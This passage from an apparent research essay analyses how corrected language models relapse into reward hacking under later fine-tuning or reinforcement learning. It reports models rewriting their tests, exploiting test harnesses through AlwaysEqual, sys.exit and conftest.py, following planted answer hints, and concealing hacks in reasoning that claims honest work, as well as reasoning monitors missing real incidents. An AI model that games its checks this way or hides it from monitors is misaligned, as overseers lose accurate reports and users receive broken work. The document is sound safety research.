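A model with no history of hacking might learn the hack just as fast. This is an objection to the direct reading, and it also weakened the indirect one.

A developer cannot assume that an uncorrected model would learn to hack slowly. The ordinary models that Wu and Tang allowed to edit their own tests tried to rewrite them almost immediately, but failed because their own code could not pass the checks they wrote. They went back to honest attempts between about steps 10 and 25, then returned to rewriting the tests and succeeded. In *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B, which had no special training in hacking, learned to overwrite an evaluation function within about 80 to 100 steps in every run. But EleutherAI found that Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless explicitly asked to look for hacks. These experiments used different loopholes and measures,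 so their step counts cannot be compared with each other or with the 22 steps above.

The objection makes it necessary to distinguish two quantities. Total risk is the risk the formula gives for the corrected model. Excess risk is the part that comes from its history:

excess risk = P(the round favors the hack) × [P(T of the corrected model < D) − P(T of a model that never hacked < D)] × harm

T is 22 for the corrected model and 164 for the model that never hacked. With checks every 100 steps, all of the corrected model's risk is therefore excess risk, but with checks every 200 steps none of it is, because the model that never hacked would also start hacking unnoticed.

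Whether total risk or excess risk matters depends on the decision. Someone choosing whether to release a model, or how often to check it, needs the total risk, because users suffer the same harm wherever the hacking came from. For these decisions, the objection does not undermine the direct reading. Excess risk matters to a developer choosing between correcting a model and returning to a version saved before it learned to hack, because returning to that version removes only the excess. When Anthropic discarded its three days of training, it also changed the environments, since otherwise the earlier version could have learned the same behavior again.

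Excess risk can be large. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a Qwen model trained first on example answers, some of them hacks, and then by RL with a hackable reward. When the researchers removed the hacks from the examples and repeated the same RL, hacking stayed near zero throughout. Earlier exposure to hacks can therefore determine whether a model hacks when a later reward is flawed. Neither version had been corrected, so the experiment doesn't show how much of this effect would remain after a correction.

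### Repairing the environment

A second criticism is that the later training is at fault. If a flawed environment teaches a model to hack, the developer should fix the environment rather than worry about how fast the model learns from it. Sondej's commenter leaned toward this view, and guessed that effort spent on unlearning would be better spent looking harder for bad behavior, patching RL environments and building ones where bad behavior is easy to notice.

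*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a thorough version of this policy. The developers removed stored files that might contain solutions, then had a dedicated hacking agent look for remaining weaknesses. They fixed what it found and ran the agent again, until it could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment. In the formula, removing exploits lowers the chance that a round favors the hack. If that chance were zero, the risk would be zero for any value of T.

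It is unlikely to reach zero, since the model in training may discover exploits that the searching agent missed. Anthropic found that flawed environments still got past its detection, and that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. It was also producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. A developer also has no control over the environments its customers build.

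Partial repairs can also redirect hacking without reducing it much. Beigi and colleagues took a model that was hacking about 40% of the time and blocked two of its three known loopholes. Sixty steps later, the model was hacking through the remaining loophole in 49% to 61% of outputs, depending on which one they had left open.

Still, the objection is right that the environment has a strong influence. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers gave models character training, which aims to instill stable values or rules, and then trained them with RL on hackable coding tasks. They evaluated the models on problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so the models could pass only by cheating. The character training did not prevent reward hacking. If good prior training offers so little protection, a developer who has to choose between enlarging T and removing flawed environments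 may well gain more by removing the environments.

The developer can also make hacking less attractive without finding the loophole. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that models hacked later and less often when they trained on easier problems. Doubling the runs from 400 to 800 steps hardly changed the hack rates, which suggests that the easier problems did not merely delay hacking. Deng and colleagues found that the order of problems also matters, and that putting easy problems first brought on hacking sooner than many other orderings. They suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for the end, when honest solutions are too rare to compete with the hacks.

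The objection does not refute the direct reading. The risk is the product of P(T < D) and the chance that a round favors the hack, so halving either one halves the risk. But the objection does limit what follows from a small T, because the best response may be to change the training rather than the model.

### Whether the test resembles real training

The developer has to choose the relearning test's learning rate, data, loophole and scoring before knowing what later training the model will undergo, so the test may not resemble that training. This objection is more serious because the direct reading depends on T predicting what will happen in practice.

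Which correction looks more durable can depend on the details of the test. On Qwen3-4B, He and colleagues compared plain SFT with a variant of GRPO that trains the model to recover from answers that have already begun to go wrong. After retraining on 500 examples of the original cheating, both models cheated about 7.5% of the time. After 2,000 examples, the model corrected by SFT cheated less than the other. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) describes a similar problem with two defenses against malicious fine-tuning. Their developers had judged them durable, but other researchers overturned those conclusions by changing details such as the random seed, the prompt template or the learning-rate schedule.

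Because of chance, a single relearning run is also only a rough guide to how quickly the model would relearn if the run were repeated. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight training recipes ten times and used five of the runs to predict when hacking would take over in the other five. The predicted median was off by 23.5% on average, even though runs of the same recipe differed only by chance.

The formula has a related weakness. It counts only rounds that favor the hack, but a correction can also erode under training that has nothing to do with hacking. A fuller version adds up the different kinds of later training:

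risk = Σ P(kind k) × P(T under kind k < D) × harm

With a detection interval of 500 steps, the invented models A and B from the earlier table both relapse unnoticed under RL with a hackable reward, but only B does under fine-tuning on unrelated data. If 5% of rounds are hackable RL and 60% are unrelated fine-tuning, A relapses unnoticed in 5% of rounds and B in 65%. A developer who had tested only RL would have picked B, because it relapses more slowly there.

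A partial remedy is to test several plausible kinds of training, repeat each run, and weight the results by how common each kind is likely to be. Where that is too expensive, simulation might help. Deng and colleagues fitted a simple simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict when hacking would take over in a model with 4 billion parameters under new settings. Its median error was 11.3%, less than half that of the five real runs. But the simulator needs data from runs in the same environment, with problems from the same pool, and a developer will not have that data for a customer's future training.

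The direct reading therefore holds only in a narrower form. A measured T supports a forecast about later training that resembles the test, and the forecast becomes less reliable as the training differs more from the test.

### Harm without further training

The formula's most serious limitation is that it assigns no risk to a model whose weights are frozen. A surviving disposition can do harm even if nobody trains the model again. It might operate only on rare inputs, or in ways the scorer cannot detect.

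The model that He and colleagues built cheated only when a prompt contained a planted hint. Suppose that a correction left this behavior intact for one unusual kind of hint, which appears in one prompt in 10,000, and that the model cheats on 70% of those prompts. A check of 200 ordinary outputs would have about a 2% chance of including a response to even one such prompt. If the model answered a million prompts a day, it would cheat about 70 times. A relearning test on ordinary prompts might miss this cheating too.

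Corrective training might even produce such a pattern. Sondej's commenter warned that a model could learn to behave well where checking is easy and badly where it is hard. Penalties in easily checked settings would then teach the model where to hack rather than to stop hacking. Sondej conceded that this was probably right, especially if RL also accidentally rewards the hidden misbehavior. Such a model's measured hack rate would stay low and its measured T might be very large, so it would count as safe on the direct reading.

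Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably expose concealed hacking. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports runs in which a model learned to hack while writing in its reasoning that it was solving the problem.

A model can also pick up a hack without any change to its weights. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had language models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory that carried over between games and a hidden way to get the solution. Many models needed several games to discover the hack, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again. There were no training steps, so T can't measure how quickly the models picked up the hack. A developer would have to count games or tasks instead.

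Models in unusual conditions have already caused serious harm, though not through corrected reward hacking. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' prompts falsely stated that they had no internet access. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, partly because the company had never tested models on an exercise with such mixed signals about what was real and no solution within the permitted scope. Anthropic later tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning, but they missed the worst incident because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

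Harm of this kind depends on how often the model meets a trigger, how it then behaves and how much damage results. T is not one of these factors, so it could matter only as evidence that a disposition survived the correction. That is the indirect reading again, which depends on the likelihood ratio. A developer who is mainly worried about rare or concealed hacking will probably learn more from testing the frozen model on more unusual inputs, with better evaluators, than from timing how fast it relearns.

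## Fine-tuning by customers

Developers don't control all the training that follows a correction, because customers fine-tune models on their own data. Anyone can fine-tune a model with public weights. *GRPO fine-tuning on Red Hat OpenShift AI* (Waters, 2026) shows software developers how to train Qwen3-4B with GRPO to call other programs correctly. Customers who lack the hardware can rent it. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises SFT and RL on open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service in which customers supply their own data, training code and rewards.

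Developers of closed models, whose weights outsiders cannot download, are changing customers' access to fine-tuning in different ways. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives a timetable for closing the company's self-serve fine-tuning. Organizations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start since May 2026, and the remaining customers will be unable to create new jobs from January 6, 2027. Their fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for existing customers.

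In September, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) announced a console preview of RL fine-tuning, with reward functions written by customers. In November, Google Cloud made supervised fine-tuning generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic has allowed some fine-tuning through Amazon's cloud, beginning with the small model described in its *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024).

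The original developer rarely sees the data customers use for fine-tuning. If the weights are public, customers can train the model on computers the developer knows nothing about. Cloud services also keep customers' data private. AWS told customers that Bedrock trains a copy of the model that only they can access. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, customers keep the training file in their own storage and can use their own encryption keys. A provider could still scan the data automatically, but the scan would have to recognize hacks that the customer's own tests may have missed.

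This also makes the detection interval hard to control. A customer who fine-tunes a model to summarize contracts has little reason to measure its hack rate on coding problems, so a relapse could last as long as the model stays in use.

Few customers would deliberately teach a model to cheat. Targeted fine-tuning might come from someone malicious, or from a customer who copies example answers from another model without noticing that some are hacks. Benign fine-tuning is closer to what most customers intend. He et al. tested corrected models under both kinds of fine-tuning.

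### Two model organisms

The first organism follows planted hints. He and colleagues took 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and added a hint toward a wrong option to 80% of them. Some hints looked like a grader's code or a data field listing the correct answer. Others were notes from the system or claims by an authority, such as an MIT researcher. The reasoning in the example answers was mostly sound, but partway through, the answers mentioned the hint, stated an intention to follow it, and then continued as if solving the problem normally.

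The researchers tested the model on 200 new questions, each with and without a hint. The exploit rate is the share of the answers it got right without the hint that changed to the planted option when the hint was added.

The second organism is GPT-OSS-20B fine-tuned on 6,000 programming answers with hidden security flaws. Training on insecure code can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model starts giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it might suggest that a user who mentions being bored try expired medications. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fit human values, and answers below 30 counted as misaligned. The misalignment rate rose from about 1.5% in the original model to 29.5% after fine-tuning.

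Neither organism is strictly a reward hacker, because both learned by imitation and were never rewarded by a flawed score. The hint organism comes closer, since it relies on what looks like a leaked answer instead of solving the question. These experiments therefore apply to reward hacking only by analogy, and the analogy is weaker for insecure code.

For the hint organism, the researchers could aim the correction at the trigger. The insecure-code organism has no particular trigger, so they used 500 general safety questions with answers written by Claude Opus 4.6.

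### PEARL

He and colleagues compared standard corrections with a variant of GRPO called Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning, or PEARL. PEARL addresses a gap in ordinary GRPO. Once a model answers honestly nearly every time, all the answers in a group earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. It also gets no practice at recovering from reasoning that has started to go wrong, although later training may push it back into such reasoning.

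For the hint organism, PEARL works as follows:

1. Sample 50 answers to each training question from the uncorrected organism, and save those that end in the planted option.
2. Optionally, warm the model up with one pass of SFT on honest answers.
3. Give the model three starting points for each question. One is the question alone, and the other two add the opening of a saved cheating answer, cut at a random place within its first 256 tokens.
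4. Have the model write four continuations from each starting point. Reward the true answer with +1 and the planted answer with −1, and discard other wrong answers.
5. Calculate the advantages separately for each starting point, then update the weights using only the text the model has just written.

The last step keeps the model from learning to write the cheating openings itself. Calculating the advantages separately for each group can also give recoveries a larger advantage. Suppose all four continuations from the question alone are honest, but only one of four recovers from a cheating opening. The first group then has no effect on the weights. In the second, the recovery gets an advantage of +1.7 and each failure gets −0.6. If the method pooled all eight, the recovery would get only about +0.8, the same as each of the four honest answers from the question alone.

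PEARL lowered GPT-OSS-20B's exploit rate to 2.0%, further than SFT or GRPO did. The corrected models answered roughly 115 of the 200 questions correctly without a hint, so the gap between SFT and PEARL is about five questions, averaged over three training runs.

The corrections seem to have changed the models' reasoning as well as their final answers. The researchers gave each model 30 questions with hints and looked at the responses that ended in the true answer. In 33% of these responses from the organism, the reasoning had been heading toward the planted option. After correction by any method, the share was 7% or less.

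### Retraining on the original bad examples

In the targeted test, He and colleagues fine-tuned each corrected model on the same examples that had created the organism. In the benign test, they started again from the corrected models and fine-tuned them on 6,000 worked solutions to math and coding problems. The table shows the exploit rates for GPT-OSS-20B.

| Correction | Before retraining | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples |
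|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

Each training step used 128 examples, so 500 examples amount to about 4 steps and 2,000 to about 16. With a threshold of 25%, T is between 4 and 16 steps for the models corrected by SFT and GRPO, and more than 16 for the PEARL model. With a threshold of 20%, T is between 4 and 16 steps for all three, so PEARL's advantage is not visible at these checkpoints.

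Google Cloud recommends at least 100 to 500 examples for fine-tuning Gemini. Five hundred cheating examples had little effect here, but a customer who made several passes over them would train the model for longer. The learning rate also matters. When He and colleagues retrained at a quarter of their usual rate and at five times their usual rate, PEARL generally remained the most durable method, but at the highest rate every correction of the hint organism had deteriorated substantially by 2,000 examples.

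PEARL's advantage doesn't seem to come only from showing the model responses that start by cheating. The researchers also tried SFT on such openings, each followed by a fixed sentence rejecting the cheat and then an honest answer. After 2,000 cheating examples, this model's exploit rate was 35.4%, almost the same as with plain SFT. Perhaps a model learns more from practicing its own recoveries than from copying one.

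However, PEARL, the GRPO variant, was less durable than SFT on Qwen3-4B after 2,000 cheating examples. He et al. suggest that SFT benefits from data aimed directly at the hint. That can't be the whole explanation, since SFT on GPT-OSS-20B used the same kind of data and was less durable than PEARL. The most durable correction for one model may therefore not be the most durable for another.

The differences were clearer for insecure code. This table shows misalignment rates as the researchers retrained GPT-OSS-20B on the original 6,000 examples for up to three passes, or 18,000 examples in total.

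| Starting model | Before retraining | 2,000 examples | 6,000 examples | 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never misaligned | 1.5% | 13.3% | 19.1% | 26.5% |
| Corrected by SFT | 3.8% | 7.2% | 10.5% | 14.8% |
| Corrected by SFT, then GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Corrected by SFT, then PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

PEARL's lead over GRPO in this table is partly due to the setup. GRPO did better without the SFT warm-up, reaching a misalignment rate of only 3.2% after 18,000 examples. PEARL also generates up to three times as many answers per question. When the researchers let GRPO generate just as many, both rates were low after 18,000 examples, at 1.5% for GRPO and 0.1% for PEARL.

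GPT-4o-mini both provided the reward during correction and judged the results, so PEARL might have taught the model to score well with that judge. He et al. checked this by having Qwen3-235B grade the answers instead. After 18,000 examples, it rated 0.5% of the PEARL model's answers as misaligned, compared with 13.3% for SFT. PEARL's advantage also held on 48 questions that the researchers had not used in training or in their main evaluation.

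### Relearning compared with first learning

The first row of the insecure-code table shows how fast the original model first learns the behavior from the same data and number of examples, which makes it the most useful row for comparing the indirect and direct readings. All three corrected models learned the behavior more slowly, so Ebbinghaus's formula would give negative savings. The original model crossed a 10% threshold before 2,000 examples and the SFT model crossed it between 2,000 and 6,000, while the GRPO and PEARL models were still below it at 18,000. Beigi and colleagues found the opposite for reward hacking, which their corrected model relearned much faster than the original model had learned it.

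On the indirect reading, a surviving disposition should make relearning faster than first learning, so these results are no evidence that one survived. But they don't show that the corrections removed it, because training on safe answers may have strengthened tendencies that compete with the harmful ones, which would slow relearning even if the original disposition were intact.

The answer is more definite on the direct reading, because the model's history lowers the risk here. For a customer fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, the PEARL model would be a safer starting point than the original model, which had never misbehaved in this way.

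With hints, too, relearning may have been slower than first learning. The original GPT-OSS-20B had an exploit rate of 26.1% before anyone trained it to cheat, and training on 2,000 examples raised that to 70.3%. Retraining the SFT-corrected model on the same examples raised its rate only from 5.9% to 35.5%.

But the retraining was much shorter. He and colleagues created the organism by training on the 2,000 examples three times in batches of 32, or about 188 steps. The retraining was a single pass in batches of 128, or about 16 steps, and started from the same learning rate. The exploit rate rose by 44 points in 188 steps the first time and by 30 points in 16 steps the second time.

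That doesn't prove relearning was faster, because the batch sizes differed and nobody reported the rate after 16 steps of the original training. A fair comparison would put the original model through the same 16 steps as the corrected ones. Without that control, the hint results are not good evidence for or against the idea that a disposition survived the correction.

The direct reading of the corrected models' results doesn't require the control, but the original model's exploit rate of 26.1% affects how to interpret them. That rate is above a threshold of 25% before any training, so T for the original model is zero. After 2,000 cheating examples, the PEARL model's exploit rate was 21.8%, lower than the original model's. A developer who considered the original model safe enough to release would have little reason to reject the PEARL model for relearning quickly on this test, but one who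 wanted to keep the rate below 10% would have to worry about both models.

### Retraining on unrelated data

Benign fine-tuning weakened the hint corrections much less than the cheating examples did. GPT-OSS-20B's exploit rate roughly doubled after benign fine-tuning, whichever of the three corrections it had received. PEARL's advantage in this test may therefore come mostly from its lower starting rate rather than from greater resistance to fine-tuning.

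The exploit rate alone also doesn't show what the models were returning to. All three remained well below the original model's 26.1%. Retraining might have revived the habit that the researchers had planted, or moved the models part of the way back to how GPT-OSS-20B ordinarily responds to hints. The difference matters on the indirect reading, because only a revival of the planted habit would suggest that the correction had left it in place. On the direct reading, the customer ends up with a model that cheats more often in either case.

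Unrelated data can also reduce cheating. GRPO alone had failed to correct Qwen3-4B, leaving its exploit rate at 74.8%, but training on the 6,000 reasoning examples lowered it to 5.2%. Those examples solve problems properly from beginning to end, so they may have worked as a correction even though none was about hints. For insecure code, the same data lowered the SFT model's misalignment rate from 3.6% to 0.9%, but He and colleagues found little change in the models corrected by GRPO and PEARL.

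### How harmless text revives forgotten knowledge

Research on unlearning gives more reason to worry about benign data, although it concerns knowledge and not reward hacking. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) made models forget information and then fine-tuned them on related text that didn't contain the answers. In one test, they used general information from public articles to retrain a model that had unlearned hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security. The average quality of its answers to hazardous questions rose from 1.27 to 6.2 on a scale from 1 to 10.

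They attribute this to associations that survive unlearning. To test this, they trained a model on lists of common names that included the pair "Anthony Mark", made it unlearn the pair, and then retrained it on text that always stopped at "Anthony". When the pair had originally appeared seven times, the model produced "Anthony Mark" in every test after 17 steps of retraining, although the retraining text never included "Mark". With three appearances it did so 23% of the time, and with one it never did.

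Hu and colleagues conclude that retraining works better when the text is related to what the model forgot. In the name experiment, English text ending in "Anthony" always brought the pair back, and lists of women's names did so 20% of the time. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did so 9% of the time, no more often than gibberish. Lists of women's names resemble the forgotten lists in both format and subject, so the experiment doesn't show which similarity matters.

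Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that a retraining text's sentence form matters more than its topic in reviving forgotten material. They first reexamined BLUR, a benchmark that ranked retraining texts by how closely their topics matched the forgotten material. In the original results, texts on closer topics revived more. But the texts differed in length, so one pass through each took a different number of training steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number of steps and compared the best scores, most of the advantage of closer topics disappeared. For a model that had forgotten Harry Potter trivia, meaningless filler text revived about as much as text about Harry Potter.

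They then separated form from topic using biographies of invented authors, which a model could not know from pretraining. The model had to forget the full names of certain authors. One retraining set asked other questions about those authors, such as where they were born. Another asked for the full names of different authors, in wording close to that of the forgotten questions. The researchers measured the similarity of two sentences, s₁ and s₂, as

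similarity = 1 − d(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|)

where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one sentence into the other, and |s| is a sentence's length. "Cart" and "cat", for example, have a similarity of 0.75. The set with similar wording averaged 0.45 against the forgotten material, and the set on the same topic averaged 0.23.

Yoon and colleagues used 50 steps of gradient ascent to make a model unlearn authors' names. Even long retraining on questions about the same authors did not bring the names back, but retraining on questions worded like the unlearned ones brought them back in a few steps. The researchers found that unlearning had suppressed stock phrases such as "The full name of the author is" more strongly than the names. Once retraining restored the phrase, the name could follow. When they paraphrased the questions in many ways before 50 steps of unlearning,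 retraining did not bring the names back.

This is good evidence that form can matter more than topic, but the experiment favors form in two ways. The invented biographies are worded much more rigidly than ordinary text. In the paper's example from the same-topic set, the question already contains the author's name, so the model can copy it and gets no practice at recalling it. On two of the three BLUR tasks, the texts with closer topics also had more similar wording, so those results can't separate the two explanations.

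On either explanation, the forgotten names must still have been in the weights, because questions about other authors could not have taught the model those names. Relearning is much weaker evidence that reward hacking was still in the weights, because a model can work out how to reward hack for itself.

If form matters for hacking too, developers would find it harder to protect a correction from fine-tuning by customers. Yoon and colleagues point out that a fine-tuning service can screen for forbidden topics much more easily than for harmless text in a familiar format. They also found that training only a small set of added weights, a method known as LoRA that takes less compute, revived forgotten material faster than training the whole model. Methods that teach a model to refuse were far more vulnerable than unlearning methods to text with similar wording. Correcting reward hacking is closer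 to teaching refusal, because it changes what the model does without trying to remove what it knows.

The benign test by He and colleagues did not cover this possibility. Their math and coding solutions look quite different from multiple-choice questions with hints, so the modest rise in cheating may understate the effect of more similar data. A harder test would use ordinary multiple-choice questions with honest answers or, for a coding model, problems laid out like the ones it used to hack. Honest answers in the familiar format might bring back the cheating or reinforce the correction.

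## Later reinforcement learning on flawed rewards

Unlike fine-tuning on examples, later RL can revive reward hacking only if the corrected model produces a hack on its own and the scorer rates that hack above the model's other answers. How often the corrected model still hacks therefore affects how long the first hack takes to appear, and how much higher the scorer rates hacks affects how fast they become more common.

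### Waiting for the first hack

Suppose each output of a corrected model has probability p of being a hack, and each training step uses N outputs. The chance that a step contains at least one hack is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a million and N is 512, each step has about a 0.05% chance of containing a hack, so the first hack takes about 1,950 steps to appear on average. If p is 3%, the first step will contain about 15 hacks.

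Developers rarely check enough outputs to tell such rates apart. Finding no hacks in 200 outputs rules out only rates above about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.001% would take about 300,000 outputs with no hacks. RL with 512 outputs per step produces that many in 600 steps, so later training can reach rare hacks that the earlier check would probably miss.

A hack also has to score higher than other answers to the same prompt, because GRPO computes each answer's advantage relative to the group. A hack that passes while the other 15 answers fail gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.9. If the other 15 solve the problem honestly, all 16 earn the same reward and the hack's advantage is zero.

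### How a rare hack spreads

The simplest model of what happens next comes from population genetics, where it describes how a useful gene spreads:

dp/dt = s · p(1 − p)

p is the hack rate, t is the number of training steps, and s is the selection strength. The hack rate rises slowly when hacks are rare, because training has few of them to reinforce, and also when they are very common, because few other answers remain to be replaced.

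The formula is easier to use with odds, p/(1 − p). A constant s multiplies the odds by the same factor at every step. With s = 0.1, the odds grow by about 10.5% per step and double every seven steps. The time to reach a threshold h from a residual rate p₀ is then

T = [logit(h) − logit(p₀)] / s

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds. Going from 3% to 25% means raising the odds from about 0.03 to 0.33, an elevenfold increase, which takes about 24 steps.

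| Residual rate | Average wait for a hack, with 512 outputs per step | Steps of selection to reach 25%, with s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 step | 24 |
| 0.1% | 2.5 steps | 58 |
| 0.001% | about 196 steps | 104 |
| 0.0001% | about 1,950 steps | 127 |

Selection takes up nearly all the time at rates of 0.1% and above, but at one in a million, most of the delay comes from waiting. A single chance hack can raise a very low rate well above its starting value, so the total delay is not simply the sum of the two columns.

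In this model, cutting the residual rate from 3% to 0.1% makes the AI look thirty times better on a check of its behavior, but multiplies the time T by only about 2.4. Doubling s halves T from any starting rate. A developer who wants to predict a relapse therefore needs to know what determines s.

### What determines the selection strength

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how much a behavior gains from one batch of GRPO:

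Δθ = κη · π · Ā

Here θ is the behavior's log-weight (the logarithm of its relative probability), π is its prevalence (the fraction of outputs that show it), and Ā is the average advantage of those outputs. The constant κη depends on the training recipe. When the developers compared their predictions with the results of 318 training runs, prevalence and advantage together predicted changes during RL better than prevalence alone. They used the predictions to suppress habits such as unnecessary formatting.

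Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* derives the same dependence for a simplified model that chooses among a few actions. The update for each action depends on how much better than average that action is, multiplied by how often the model takes it.

If each update is proportional to the hack rate p, then s is small when hacks are rare, whereas the simple formula treats s as constant. The hack rate then grows at a speed roughly proportional to p² rather than p, so halving a small residual rate about doubles T instead of adding seven steps.

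GRPO probably falls in between, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In a group of 16 answers where all the others fail, a single hack gets an advantage of 3.9, but four hacks get only 1.7 each. Four times as many hacks therefore produce about 1.8 times the total push toward hacking.

The advantage depends on how well the model can do without hacking. In a toy example from Geodesic, a model solves 80% of its tasks when it tries honestly, while a hack always earns the reward. If hacking and honest work start equally likely, the model ends up hacking. If hacking starts rare enough, the model first learns to do the tasks honestly, but continued training eventually moves it to hacking because hacking still earns slightly more.

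The outcome changes if honest work is rewarded as much as hacking. When two behaviors are rewarded equally, the one that starts out more common receives larger updates and becomes even more common. A corrected model that can honestly solve every problem in its later training might therefore stay honest even though the loopholes are still open.

Chance also affects which behavior the model learns. When Geodesic simulated training on small samples of outputs, runs from the same starting point ended with different behaviors, depending on which actions the model sampled in the first few steps. Some starting points that looked safe in calculations using the average update still led to hacking in some runs. This is one reason T can vary between repeated runs of the same training.

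### Behaviors that spread without being rewarded

A behavior can also become more common because it tends to accompany something the scorer rewards. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an exact expression for how the average level of any trait changes in a training step:

change in the trait = Cov(ω, z) + E[ω · Δz]

Here z is an output's score on the trait, and ω is the output's probability after the step divided by its probability before. Biologists call this the Price equation. The first term, a covariance, is large if the step makes outputs with the trait more probable. The second term measures changes in the scores themselves. It is zero for hacking, because whether an output hacks the tests doesn't depend on which version of the model wrote it.

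If z is 1 for a hack and 0 otherwise, the covariance equals p times the average relative gain in a hack's probability. For example, if 3% of outputs are hacks and a training step makes each of them 10% more probable, the hack rate rises by 0.3 percentage points. The simple formula above is the special case where this relative gain is s(1 − p).

The Price equation does not require the scorer to reward the trait itself. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestion was right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the training condition, so following it was sometimes a good way to earn reward. After each of 100 updates, the researchers used the equation to estimate how much more the model followed wrong suggestions.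 The running total of these estimates closely matched the change they measured directly.

In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, every term could be calculated exactly. A trait became more common if it was positively correlated with answer quality and less common if it was negatively correlated. If no answer showed the trait, it could not spread, which is the sampling condition again.

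This matters for a correction like the one He and colleagues applied to their hint-following model. A later developer might train the corrected model on questions whose hints are usually right, with a scorer that accepts only correct answers. Following hints would then usually earn reward, so the behavior could spread again even though the scorer has no flaw of the usual kind. Under the direct reading, such training has to count as a round that favors the hack.

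By itself, the Price equation can explain a relapse only after it happens, because calculating ω requires the model that the training step produces. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which aims to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can act on the cause. For a corrected model, it would be useful to know whether a short T comes from a generous scorer, the residual rate or something else about the model.

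### Switching the reward on a reward hacker

An experiment by Beigi and colleagues helps separate these causes. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open coding model with about 14 billion weights, on 3,200 competition problems. The model was given only the problem statements and had to discover any weaknesses in the tests for itself.

It could exploit the tests in three ways. It could use AlwaysEqual, the object that evaluates as equal to everything. It could call sys.exit, a command that can end the program before a test fails. It could also use conftest.py, a settings file that the testing tool loads automatically and that can change how the tests run or report their results.

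The researchers tracked both the hack rate and how well the model could explain a fixed set of sample hacks. Two other language models graded its answers from 0 to 5 on three points: whether the hack solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and how it worked. The probe score is the share of hacks for which the model scored at least 4 on all three points.

During the first round of training, the model's understanding developed before its hacking did. Its ability to judge correctness passed the researchers' threshold around step 27, followed by its ability to predict the evaluator around step 47 and to explain the exploit around step 103. Sustained hacking began at step 164. At step 40, the model's reasoning described 82% of the sample hacks as correct solutions. By step 200, it described only 14% as correct and 74% as wrong.

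At about step 180, when the hack rate was near 40% and the probe score was 0.74, the researchers copied the model and continued training the copies with different rewards. They did not tell the model about the change.

| Reward after the switch | Hack rate | Probe score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Same hackable tests | continued toward a ceiling of about 65% | 0.78 |
| Gold reward | fell to 6% within 20 steps, then to 3% | 0.71 |
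| Random numbers between 0 and 1 | 4% to 7% | close to 0.15, the level of an honest model |

The gold reward almost eliminated hacking, and the share of programs that passed both sets of tests recovered toward 49%. But the probe score barely fell, and it also stayed high, at 0.73, when the researchers kept the original tests and closed all three loopholes.

In the copies with only one loophole left open, hacking moved to that loophole. The model's ability to explain the exploit again rose first, 12 to 17 steps before it began using the exploit more.

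In the relapse experiment described earlier, the researchers trained a copy of the model on the gold reward for 80 steps and then restored the original hackable tests. The copy relearned reward hacking in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

### How much the residual rate explains

The corrected model began its second round of hackable training with a hack rate of 3%, and the original model presumably began its first with a lower rate. That difference might explain the fast relapse without any hidden disposition. The selection formulas can roughly test this idea, but the results are only illustrative because neither the formulas nor the numbers were fitted to the training data.

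If selection strength s is constant, it must be about 0.108 for the hack rate to rise from 3% to 25% in 22 steps. For the original model to take 164 steps at the same strength, its hack rate must have started at about 7 in a billion. At 512 outputs per step, such a model would take about 290,000 steps to produce its first hack, but in the sorting example that Beigi and colleagues describe, the model was already using AlwaysEqual at step 40. The 3% residual rate therefore can't explain the whole gap between 22 and 164 steps if selection strength was constant. Either selection was stronger the second time, or the correction left behind something besides the 3% hack rate.

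The result changes completely if selection grows stronger as hacks become more common.

| How the gain in log-odds per step depends on the hack rate p | Starting rate that would make the first round take 164 steps |
|---|---|
| It does not depend on p | 7 in a billion |
| It grows with √(p(1 − p)), as in GRPO with large groups and a reward that only hacks earn | about 0.1% |
| It grows with p(1 − p), as in Geodesic's toy model | about 0.4% |

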